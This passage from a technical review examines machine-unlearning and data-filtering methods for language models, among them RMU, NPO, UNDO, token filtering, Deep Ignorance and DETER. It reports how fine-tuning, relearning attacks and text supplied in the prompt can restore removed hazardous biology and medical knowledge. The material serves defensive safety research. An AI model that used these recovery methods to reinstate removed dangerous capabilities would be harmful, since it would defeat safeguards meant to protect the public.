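The forget set doesn't have to be intact either. Wang and colleagues applied NPO and RMU to the language model Zephyr-7B using damaged versions of the WMDP forget set. Randomly masking up to about 30% of the tokens, or having a language model rewrite the passages, made little difference to accuracy on the WMDP questions or MMLU after unlearning. Masking more made forgetting less effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that the words that matter most for forgetting usually survive such changes.

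This is encouraging for developers who have only excerpts or summaries of the hazardous material. But a passage with a third of its words missing is still clearly about its subject. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the forget set lacks a whole branch of the subject, or when unlabelled text on the topic ends up in the retain set, as it did in Cloud and colleagues' runs with incomplete labels.

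Editing is also fast. These are the times that Lu and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B, in seconds:

| Procedure | Authors | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (fine-tuning again without the forget set) | 1,224 | 7,853 |
| Gradient ascent | 31 | 30 |
| Gradient difference | 55 | 109 |
| NPO | 137 | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning with a classifier | 471 | 1,595 |

Retraining from scratch would take far longer than the times in the first row, since it would mean repeating the pretraining as well. But the times for editing leave out the search for good settings. A developer may have to try many values of γ, β or the learning rate, and needs a way to decide which edited model is best. Even so, dozens of attempts at NPO would take almost no compute compared with pretraining a large model again.

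Speed matters most when someone discovers a problem after release. A developer who learns that a model gives useful answers about a dangerous pathogen could edit the model the same day, accepting some overshoot and some damage to its knowledge of harmless biology while working on a better solution. Matching a retrained model is then less important than removing the dangerous answers quickly, provided that users can't easily train the knowledge back in.

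Repeated edits are harder to justify. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues split 3.3 million tokens of news into four forget sets and removed them one after another with gradient ascent, NPO and their variants. Performance on retained articles tended to fall substantially as the removals accumulated. A developer could instead return to the original model each time and remove everything requested so far in a single edit, but performance on retained articles also fell as the forget set grew.

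## Whether the topic returns under further training

An edited model can give exactly the same answers as a retrained one and still learn the removed topic much faster than the retrained one would. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model on a few million words of biology. Some developers keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning, so their customers can do something similar.

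A relearning test measures how easily the topic returns. Researchers fine-tune the edited model on text about the topic and, at regular intervals, measure its loss on other text about the topic. They can report how much training text it took to bring the loss back to the original model's level, or how close the loss came to that level after a fixed amount of text.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without the retrained model's learning curve, because any model learns about biology if it trains on enough of it. The retrained model is the same size and also knows English, so its curve shows how much a model learns from the relearning text when its only prior knowledge of the topic comes from text the filter missed.

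A high loss at the start of the test is no protection. Suppose an edit overshoots and leaves a model with a forget loss 4 above the original's, while a retrained model's is only 1 above it. Relearning halves the edited model's excess every 2 million tokens and the retrained model's every 10 million. The table shows how much text each model needs to bring its excess down to three different thresholds:

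| Threshold | Edited model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above the original | 4 million tokens | 0 |
| 0.5 above | 6 million | 10 million |
| 0.0625 above | 12 million | 40 million |

The edited model appears to resist relearning better than the retrained model at the first threshold, but it needs less than a third as much text as the retrained model to reach the last one.

General damage can also distort the test, because a model that has become worse at English learns everything more slowly. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues started some relearning runs from earlier checkpoints in the retraining, checkpoints with the same loss on general topics as the model being tested.

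### Biology and medicine

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on a mixture of half biology and half other articles. They counted the steps until the biology loss was down to that of the original model. The last column compares the biology each model needed with the 137 million tokens of it in the original training data:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Share of the original's biology |
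|---|---|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Retrained without biology | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Retrained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

After RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations on forget text, the model needed only about a seventh as much biology text to relearn the subject as the retrained models did. Most of what the original model had learned about biology must still have been in the RMU model's weights in some form. The retrained models also needed less biology text than the original had trained on, presumably because they had already learned English and many facts from other subjects.

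The stricter filter removed three more subjects but delayed relearning by only 25 steps. All three step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference may be a single measuring interval. (A model whose biology parameters had been set apart during training and then deleted also took 350 steps.)

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on medicine. They fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until the loss on such articles matched that of the model trained on unfiltered data. For each model they used the learning rate that got it there in the fewest steps. These are the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters:

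| Model | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 1 |
| Retrained, medical documents removed | 1.5 |
| Retrained, medical tokens excluded from the loss | 3 |
| Retrained, medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | 13 |

The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, much like the edited model's loss in the invented example.

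The last three rows are all models "retrained without medicine", but the last needed almost nine times as much text as the first of the three. Document filtering leaves medical sentences in the documents it keeps, so the model trained on filtered documents probably knew some medicine before the test began. The model trained with placeholders had to learn even the vocabulary during the test. An edited model can therefore look almost as good as a retrained one, or far worse, depending on how well the retrained model's data was filtered.

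### Why the token counts differ between studies

The gap between RMU and document filtering was more than sixfold for biology but only 1.5-fold for medicine. The two tests differ in several ways, and Lee and colleagues used a third design to test their Korean and arithmetic models.

| Topic | Text used for relearning | Amount | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Up to 92 million biology tokens | Text needed to match the original's loss |
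| Medicine | PubMed articles | As much as each model needed | Text needed to match the original's loss |
| Korean | Korean web pages | About 8 million tokens | Loss during 500 steps |
| Multiplication and division | Arithmetic problems mixed with English | About 2 million tokens | Accuracy during 500 steps |

The step counts of the two tests are not comparable, because a step in the biology test used about 260,000 tokens of biology, while a step in the Korean test used at most about 16,000 tokens of Korean. The Korean test's 500 steps therefore used less text on the topic than the 50 steps that restored biology to the RMU model.

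Relearning texts also differ in how closely they resemble the original model's training data. The original Wikipedia model had trained on a lot of biology from the same encyclopaedia, so another model could match its loss only by learning roughly as much biology. The original medical model had trained on educational web pages, which are written differently from research articles. A model fine-tuned on PubMed can lower its loss by learning the style of those articles, so it may match the original model's loss without learning as much medicine. This could explain part of why the gap is smaller for medicine, but nobody has tested it.

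The learning rate matters because an edited model may need only a small correction, whereas a retrained one has to change many weights a lot. At a low learning rate, the small correction is fairly quick but the large change takes very long, so using one low rate for both models would exaggerate the difference between them. Lee and colleagues avoid this by running every relearning test at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and taking the best result at each point. Their curves show what an attacker could achieve by trying all ten. They report that even the retrained model reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this demanding test.

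The choice of threshold also has a large effect, as the invented example shows. The original model's performance on the topic is a natural choice, but it is easier to match if the original knew little about the topic. If the topic was rare in the original's training data, every model may reach the threshold quickly, and the differences between methods will look small.

### Relearning from text that doesn't contain the answers

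Researchers can also detect leftover knowledge without a retrained model, by training the unlearned model further on text that couldn't have taught it the answers. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls further training "relearning" only if the text is insufficient to teach the tested answers, and "learning" otherwise.

Researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, forget 200 questions and answers about ten of the invented authors in TOFU. They then fine-tuned it on some of those questions and answers, leaving out every one that mentioned a particular book, and asked it about that book. In one case, the model gave the title as "Tensor Law" before this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on text that mentioned only another of the author's books, it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". The title is invented and wasn't in the fine-tuning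 text, so it almost certainly came from the model's weights.

Further training brought the topic back more than 70% of the time after a light edit and less often after a longer one. The success rate fell after about 40 steps of further training, perhaps because the model had started to answer with the titles it was now training on.

In a second experiment, closer to the safety problem, Hu and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B to remove weapons-related knowledge, using the WMDP material. They then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs that GPT had written from public articles, after making sure the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 70 questions, and the original model averaged 5.92.

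| Editing method | After the edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These scores are harder to interpret than the book title. They measure how relevant an answer is to the question, and the edited models often wrote near-gibberish. Fine-tuning on any well-written prose might have raised the scores by making the answers readable again. A model of this size retrained without the hazardous text would show how much of the rise is due to recovered knowledge, but it would be very expensive to train.

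### Matching the retrained model's outputs

All these edited models differed visibly from retrained ones before relearning began. Lee and colleagues tested whether an edited model whose outputs matched a retrained model's would also relearn the topic as slowly. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model.

In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct next token at each position. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to reproduce all of them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q is

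Σ p · ln(p/q),

summed over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "oak", "bird" and "car" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.025. It is zero only if the two agree completely.

The experiment needs four models:

1. The original model, trained on English and Korean.
2. The retrained model, trained only on English, which serves as the teacher.
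3. A student that starts from the original model's weights.
4. A student that starts from random weights.

Both students trained on English and Korean text to match the retrained model's probabilities, so on Korean text they learned to make the same poor predictions as a model that had never been trained on Korean. For both students, the divergence fell almost to zero. Lee and colleagues then ran relearning tests on the teacher and both students, and repeated the whole experiment with arithmetic, using models of 300 million parameters.

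The student that started from the original model's weights quickly relearned Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in the other. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the retrained model. This held at every learning rate tested.

The second student, which started from random weights, helps explain why the first relearned Korean so quickly. Both students had the same teacher and the same text, and both ended with a divergence close to zero. The first student's advantage therefore can't be due to small remaining differences in output, or to Korean picked up from the training text. Only the starting weights differed, so the quick relearning must come from something that survived in the first student's weights.

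The two students should score nearly the same on any measure of forgetting that depends only on outputs, such as forget loss, forget quality or FADE. An edit could therefore score perfectly on all of these measures and still leave the topic easy to restore. Such an edit would not meet the formal definition of unlearning, but nobody can check directly whether a transformer meets it.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is a × b and the right output on the topic is 5. The original network has a = 1 and b = 5. An edit sets a to 0 and leaves b at 5, so the output is 0. A network that never learned the topic might have a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, which gives an output of 0.01, almost the same as the edited network's.

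Both networks are then trained to output 5, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. Each step changes a by 0.01 × error × b, and b by 0.01 × error × a. The edited network's large b makes a grow quickly, so its output passes 4.5 after 8 steps. In the other network, both weights are small, so each makes the other grow only slowly, and the output takes about 85 steps to pass 4.5.

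Bruce Lee, the study's first author, gives a similar explanation for real networks in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Weights that help with one capability usually help with many others, so an edit that preserves those other capabilities leaves most of these weights in place. Further training then only has to reconnect them to the suppressed outputs. Lee concedes that he has no formal argument that this must happen.

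### Distilling an edited model into a new one

The result with the random student suggests a way to make an edit last. Developers who want to avoid retraining can use an edited model as the teacher instead of a retrained one. Lee and colleagues call this method Unlearn-and-Distill. They edit the original model with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU, then train a new model from random weights to reproduce the edited model's outputs on the original training text. That text doesn't need labels, since only the edit uses them.

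The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the edited models they imitated, for all three editing methods and on both tasks, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the retrained model. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, which had also been the poorest edit. A distilled model can learn whatever the edited model's probabilities still reveal about the topic, so some of the skill probably carries over when the edit is poor.

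The overshoot also carries over to the student. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 of a model that gives each of the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability. A student that copies these outputs will be about as bad at Korean, although a model trained only on English would do somewhat better. So the student may relearn Korean like a retrained model but behave differently from one before relearning starts.

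By the same measurements, these language models were weak. The original model's loss on English was 4.94, which means it gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of only about 0.7%. A model with so little training may have less knowledge that an edit could fail to remove, or less that a student needs to recover.

The main drawback of Unlearn-and-Distill is the compute needed to train a whole new model. It is most attractive to companies that distil their models anyway, into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, because they could apply unlearning to the large model first with little extra compute.

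### Damaging the weights and repairing them

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is an attempt to get some of this protection for less computation. Instead of starting the student from random weights, Lee and colleagues start it from a damaged copy of the edited model:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the edited model's weights, and N is random numbers like those used to initialize a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. The weights stay the same when α = 0. When α and β are both 1, the student starts as an ordinary untrained network, so UNDO is the same as Unlearn-and-Distill.

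Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 in most of their experiments. If a weight is 0.5, the random number is 0.03 and α is 0.6, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.202. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight rather than adding noise. When Lee and colleagues varied both settings, α had much more effect than β on both robustness and the compute required. Shrinking the weights without adding any noise can also work.

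In the two-weight network, shrinking b from 5 to 2 raises the number of relearning steps from 8 to 33, well short of 85. Real networks use b for other things too, so shrinking it also damages retained abilities. The last stage of UNDO repairs them by distilling from the undamaged edited model. Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass over the training data.

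To measure robustness, they run the relearning test on three models and calculate

(P_UNDO − P_edited) / (P_retrained − P_edited),

where P is each model's performance on the topic after the attack. For example, if the edited model gets back to 80% accuracy on multiplication and division, the retrained one reaches 50% and the UNDO model 56%, the result is 0.8. A value of 1 means that the topic returns no faster than it does after retraining.

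Robustness and computation both rose with α. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with computation, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. Getting halfway to the retrained model's robustness took about 30% of the computation needed for retraining. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest settings, UNDO matched retraining with 60–80% of the computation.

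With α at 0.6, UNDO also resisted relearning better than other methods designed for that purpose. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, searches for weights that can be changed slightly with little effect on the outputs. Another, representation noising, adds noise to the network's internal representations of the topic. Both resisted short attacks better than long ones, and much of the topic had returned after 500 steps.

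UNDO may save less computation than Lee and colleagues' count of training steps suggests, because each distillation step also requires running the teacher on the same text. By the usual estimate, computing a model's outputs takes a third of the work of a full training step, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation for each step. In the arithmetic experiment, where both kinds of training used batches of the same size, 60–80% of the steps would require about 80–107% of the computation.

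The stopping rule also favours UNDO, because a retrained model would need less compute too if it stopped at 95% of its final performance. On the invented loss curve that illustrated the compute ratio, a model comes within 5% of its final loss after about 42% of its training. Stopping early could also lower arithmetic accuracy further. The original model got 87.5% of additions and subtractions right, MaxEnt reduced this to 79.5%, and a student that stops at 95% of the MaxEnt model's accuracy could end at about 76%.

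The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO slowed relearning in every combination of subject and editing method, but it also reduced scores on the general exam questions in MMLU by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that the repair was too short, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. They also had no Gemma model retrained without the hazardous text, so the claim that UNDO matches retraining rests on the experiments with Korean and arithmetic.

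### Whether filtering would do as well

A critic of the study argued that filtering could replace the edit. If a model edited with RMU behaves roughly like the original on harmless text and produces noise on text about the topic, the edit amounts to a classifier inside the model that detects such text. A developer could instead train a separate classifier on a small labelled sample, discard the text it flags, and distil the original model on the rest.

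The team replied that the original model's probabilities can reveal the topic even on harmless text. Suppose a retained story contains "the bird sat on the fence". A model trained on this sentence learns only that "fence" can follow "the bird sat on the". But the original model may give "branch" a probability of 0.3 and "tree" 0.2, and a student trained to reproduce these probabilities also learns where birds usually sit. The classifier can't prevent this, because the sentence doesn't mention trees.

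In a preliminary experiment on TinyStories, the team left the forget stories out of the distillation text, and the student still did well on them. With English and Korean, leaving out the Korean text did keep the student from learning Korean. They think the outcome depends on how similar the contexts are. A story about a bird is very like a story about a tree, but an English web page rarely leads the original model to predict Korean.

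This answers the objection only in part. An RMU-edited teacher may reveal the topic in the same way, since its outputs on harmless text should hardly differ from the original's. The team expected even small differences there to matter but hadn't run the experiment. They also report that Unlearn-and-Distill failed on stories about trees. They edited a small teacher so that it could no longer tell such stories and distilled it into a small student, but the student easily relearned to tell them. The method worked on Korean and arithmetic, which are fairly easy to tell apart from the retained text. Stories about trees are harder to separate, as is virology if a developer wants to keep the rest of biology.

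Ordinary retraining on filtered text avoids this leak because it has no teacher. It requires labels for all the training data, but a classifier can do most of the labelling. Rathi and Radford trained theirs on 8.2 million labelled tokens. If their largest model trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 0.02% of its training text, close to the 0.01% that UNDO needs. Applying the classifier to everything else took a small fraction of the computation used to train the model. UNDO's advantage in labelling is therefore much smaller than the difference between 0.01% and 100%.

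Editing first also lets developers test the edited model, and redo the edit if necessary, before distilling it. With filtering, they can check only after training what the model has learned, including anything it learned by combining harmless-looking texts.

Lee's conclusion from these experiments is more pessimistic than the paper's. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, he writes that a robust edit that takes little compute is probably impossible for networks trained in the usual way, because removing a capability means rebuilding the structure that supports it. He thinks robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage alone does not guarantee it. The nearly linear relationship between compute and robustness for Korean fits this view. But Korean made up half of that model's training data, and UNDO damages all the weights alike. Damage aimed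 at the weights that matter most for a narrow topic might need far less repair, and the team considers this a promising direction.

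## How good a standard the retrained model is

A model retrained without a topic always learns something about it, although comparing an edited model with a retrained one assumes otherwise. How much it learns depends on how much of the topic the filter missed and on what can be learned about the topic from the remaining text. Two retrained models can therefore set quite different standards for the same edit.

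### What a model knows about a topic it never read

A 26-million-parameter model retrained without deadline stories still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. Roland and colleagues report a ratio of 0.96 for their retrained models on the 44 core categories. If all 48 categories are equal in size, roughly 42,000 of the dataset's 2 million stories are about deadlines. The original model had read some 27,000 of these by the time it predicted deadline stories as well as the retrained model did.

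The stories are mostly ordinary English, which the retrained model had learned over a whole training run, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that it had learned 65% of what the stories could teach it about deadlines. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models, most of the improvement on any subject comes from general language structure, which a model can learn just as well from text about other things.

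The ratio can be far lower for a technical subject. The model retrained on Wikipedia without the biology articles had a ratio of 0.05 on biology, though this was calculated somewhat differently. An article about enzymes probably contains many terms and facts that a model can't learn from articles about history. So no single ratio indicates ignorance of every topic, and a ratio that shows successful removal for one topic could mean heavy damage for another.

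A model still learns from text that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from its English training documents, because a few of them contained a French phrase or sentence. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that the loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

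Roland and colleagues tested a much worse filter. They labelled only half of the training data for an 800-million-parameter model, so the model still trained on unlabelled text about the four technical subjects they wanted to remove. Its average ratio on those subjects was 0.85. Anyone who used this model as the reference would accept an edit that removed very little.

### Missed text and lost text

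Lowering a filter's cut-off catches more text on the topic but also discards more useful text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report both errors for a classifier that looks for medical documents in FineWeb-Edu. The cut-off that best balanced the two errors would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. They chose a lower cut-off that caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical, and it discarded a fifth of all the text.

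The weak Wikipedia filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environment. The strict filter took away more knowledge of biology, but it set the model back by 67% of its training on those three neighbouring subjects, compared with 7% for the weak filter.

Which filter is better depends on what the developer wants to keep. Shilov and colleagues compared the models at checkpoints with the same loss on other text. The strictly filtered model had the higher biology loss when that text covered general topics such as history, but the weakly filtered model had the higher biology loss when it covered the three neighbouring subjects.

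A developer could easily hold an edit to an unfair standard by requiring it to match the strictly filtered model's loss on biology, because that model forgot more, and the weakly filtered model's loss on chemistry, because that model kept more. Neither retrained model meets both requirements, so it would be odd to call an edit a failure for missing one.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford get a better trade-off by filtering tokens instead of documents, which spares the recipe on a page that also covers diabetes.

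This requires a label for every token, and nobody could label billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes another model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. They labelled a sample of text in four steps:

1. Run the text through Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and record which of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features are active on each token.
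2. Have one language model describe each feature in words and another decide whether the description is medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
3. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
4. Mark the tokens next to it as well if at least one medical feature is active on them, and repeat until nothing changes. This is meant to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

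Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training set would cost too much, so they used the labelled sample to train a small classifier. The classifier processes text in both directions, because the words showing that "virus" means a computer virus may come later in the sentence.

The token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items that should have been flagged and were, and a perfect score is 1. The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but its task was easier because it only had to label whole documents. Even a perfect document classifier can't separate text about diabetes from a recipe in the same document.

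To compare the two kinds of filter, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with many different cut-offs. Across the range they tested, when a token-filtered and a document-filtered model had the same loss on medical articles, the token-filtered one had a lower loss on biology articles.

The comparison may slightly favour token filtering. Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder method to clean the test articles too, so medical words that the method overlooks may be missing from both the filter and the test. However, token filtering also has an advantage on exam questions, which don't have this problem.

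Loss masking filters a token by excluding it from the loss, while removal replaces it with a placeholder. The two methods differ in what the model can learn from the words around the token. Suppose the classifier flags "penicillin" and "bacteria" in the sentence "Penicillin killed the bacteria, so she went home". With loss masking, the model still uses both words to predict "went home", so it can learn that penicillin tends to come before a recovery. With removal, it learns only that something killed something and she went home.

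Labelling errors weaken the filter quickly. The token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random to simulate a worse classifier. Flipping 10% of them, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. The first few extra errors did the most harm.

A lower cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model worse at everything. Coarse labels are less of a problem than wrong ones. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document and trained the classifier on those labels, the filter was only slightly worse. Such labels could help with subjects for which no autoencoder has suitable features.

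### Answers and refusals after filtering

At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On the US exam and the medical questions in MMLU, token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but had no effect on other subjects.

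Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models scored three to four times lower than the unfiltered model for relevance and coherence. Their correctness scores were lower by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper and up to 20 according to another. One filtered model's answer included the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another's described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

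So a retrained model may answer medical questions fluently and wrongly, and a developer would probably prefer it to decline. One might expect this to be hard to teach, since the model has to recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained the models to reply to health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to other requests normally. They then tried new questions of both kinds:

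| Training data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | Twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens excluded from the loss | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Almost none |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more than of other requests | Many |

Rathi and Radford think that the models learn to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. After removal, medical words are almost entirely new to the model, so it can easily learn to refuse whenever they appear. Document filtering leaves many medical words in the remaining pages, which makes familiar and unfamiliar tokens harder to tell apart.

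They checked this explanation by testing whether a simple classifier could tell neurology text from infectious disease text using the models' activations. The classifier did worse with the filtered models than with the unfiltered one, although it was nearly as good at telling medicine from everything else. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it answer neurology questions while refusing ones about infections.

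An edited model can be useful without giving the same wrong answers as the retrained model. But if developers plan to use refusals, the fair comparison is between the edited and retrained models after both have had refusal training.

### A filter for hazardous biology

Medicine is a harmless stand-in for the subjects that developers most want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest.

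Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for technical terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set of WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. About 92% of training documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the data. In the second stage, a classifier judges the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

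They trained the original model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. The retrained models had the same number of tokens, with a little repetition to make up for what the filter removed:

| Filter | First stage of training | Second stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Discard every document with two or more terms (8.42%) | Discard every document with two or more terms (9.36%) |
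| Weak | Same as the strong filter | Discard only those that the classifier also flags (4.96%) |

WMDP's multiple-choice questions are a poor test of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and the original model got only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. For one, they kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess without reading the question. For the other, they measured the probability the model gave each answer when it wasn't shown the options.

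The retrained models did no better than chance when they couldn't see the answer options. With the options, they did worse than the original model but better than models edited by circuit breaking, which pushes the activations for text on the topic in a direction unrelated to the original ones. Circuit breaking removed slightly more knowledge than retraining when tested with the options, and slightly less when tested without them. Filtering the training data caused no clear loss of general knowledge.

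O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the retrained models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, more than ten times longer than existing edited models did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but didn't improve the retrained models' answers about hazardous biology. This is good evidence that the edited models still contained the hazardous knowledge, since the Wikipedia text was unrelated to it.

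The evidence on how long the retrained models can resist fine-tuning is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues describe runs at only one learning rate, and an attacker who tried several might recover the topic sooner. They also concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They think it may be harder to obtain text to train on. Building the WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000, even though it contains only fairly harmless material.

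### Supplying the topic in the prompt

A retrained model lacks the removed facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the retrained models did well, as did the original. A user with a search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter removed.

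Models edited with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when given the abstract, and so did models with both the filter and the edit. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

By the standard of retraining, the circuit-breaking models overshot. A model that had never trained on hazardous biology should be able to find an answer in a paragraph, much as a person who has never studied law can look up a clause in a contract. For a developer worried about weapons, however, the overshoot is useful. (O'Brien and colleagues add that a model which only repeats what a search tool finds gives a person little help, since the person could use the tool directly.)

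A company that keeps its weights private could use this ability by filtering the subject out of the training data and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing documents.

Filtering may also work this well only for factual knowledge. Some studies have found that models trained on less toxic text are easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small and fairly distinct set of documents. On that view, a retrained model is a good reference for removing technical knowledge such as virology, but a bad one for removing behaviour such as insults.

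### Training against the topic as well

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further than filtering. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP biology documents with false information and added the altered documents to the last stage of training. This didn't clearly slow relearning, and it often made the models better at the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology taught the models enough to exploit hints in the questions.

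Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a simpler method. They filter the training data and then use some of the discarded documents as negative examples:

1. Rank the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how medical they are, and remove the top ones until 20% of the text is gone.
2. Train a new model on the remaining text.
3. Every 50 updates, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which make up 5% of the original text. The learning rate for this step is five times the usual one, or three times for the largest model.

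Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model. Here, 50 updates of ordinary training follow each ascent step and can repair the damage to other subjects. The ascent steps add only about 2% to the computation.

The results depend heavily on how the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates, keeps its running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for the two kinds of step. When they used shared averages for a 113-million-parameter model, its medical loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. This didn't mean better removal, because its biology loss also rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

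To test the models, they used the same relearning test on PubMed articles as Rathi and Radford. These are the amounts of text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss, in millions of tokens:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
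| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest DETER model needed about 20 times as much text as the model with filtering alone. (RMU does better than filtering here, unlike in Rathi and Radford's test, because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had never trained on the medical documents.)

DETER did little harm to other subjects. At the largest size, the loss on general web text was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's with DETER and 0.02 below it with filtering alone. On the correct answers to biology questions, the loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's with DETER and 0.44 above it with filtering alone. At the smallest size, the increases on biology were 1.01 with DETER and 0.49 with filtering alone.

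Starting gradient ascent later makes a model even harder to teach. When it began after 60% of training, the 521-million-parameter model needed 16 times as much text as a model trained with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when it ran from the start. But the later start also hurt the model's performance on biology more.

### What the token counts measure

Both amounts of fine-tuning data are tiny. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest model trained with filtering alone matched the unfiltered model after two or three steps, and the DETER model after about 51. The factor of 20 is therefore rather uncertain. If filtering alone had needed exactly three steps, the factor would be 17. Glarou and Jaggi averaged over three fine-tuning runs but trained each model only once.

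Nobody can learn medicine from 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of one book. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, and these results suggest what happened instead. The figures for the 521-million-parameter models show how far this loss was above the unfiltered model's:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | When the PubMed loss matches |
|---|---|---|
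| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

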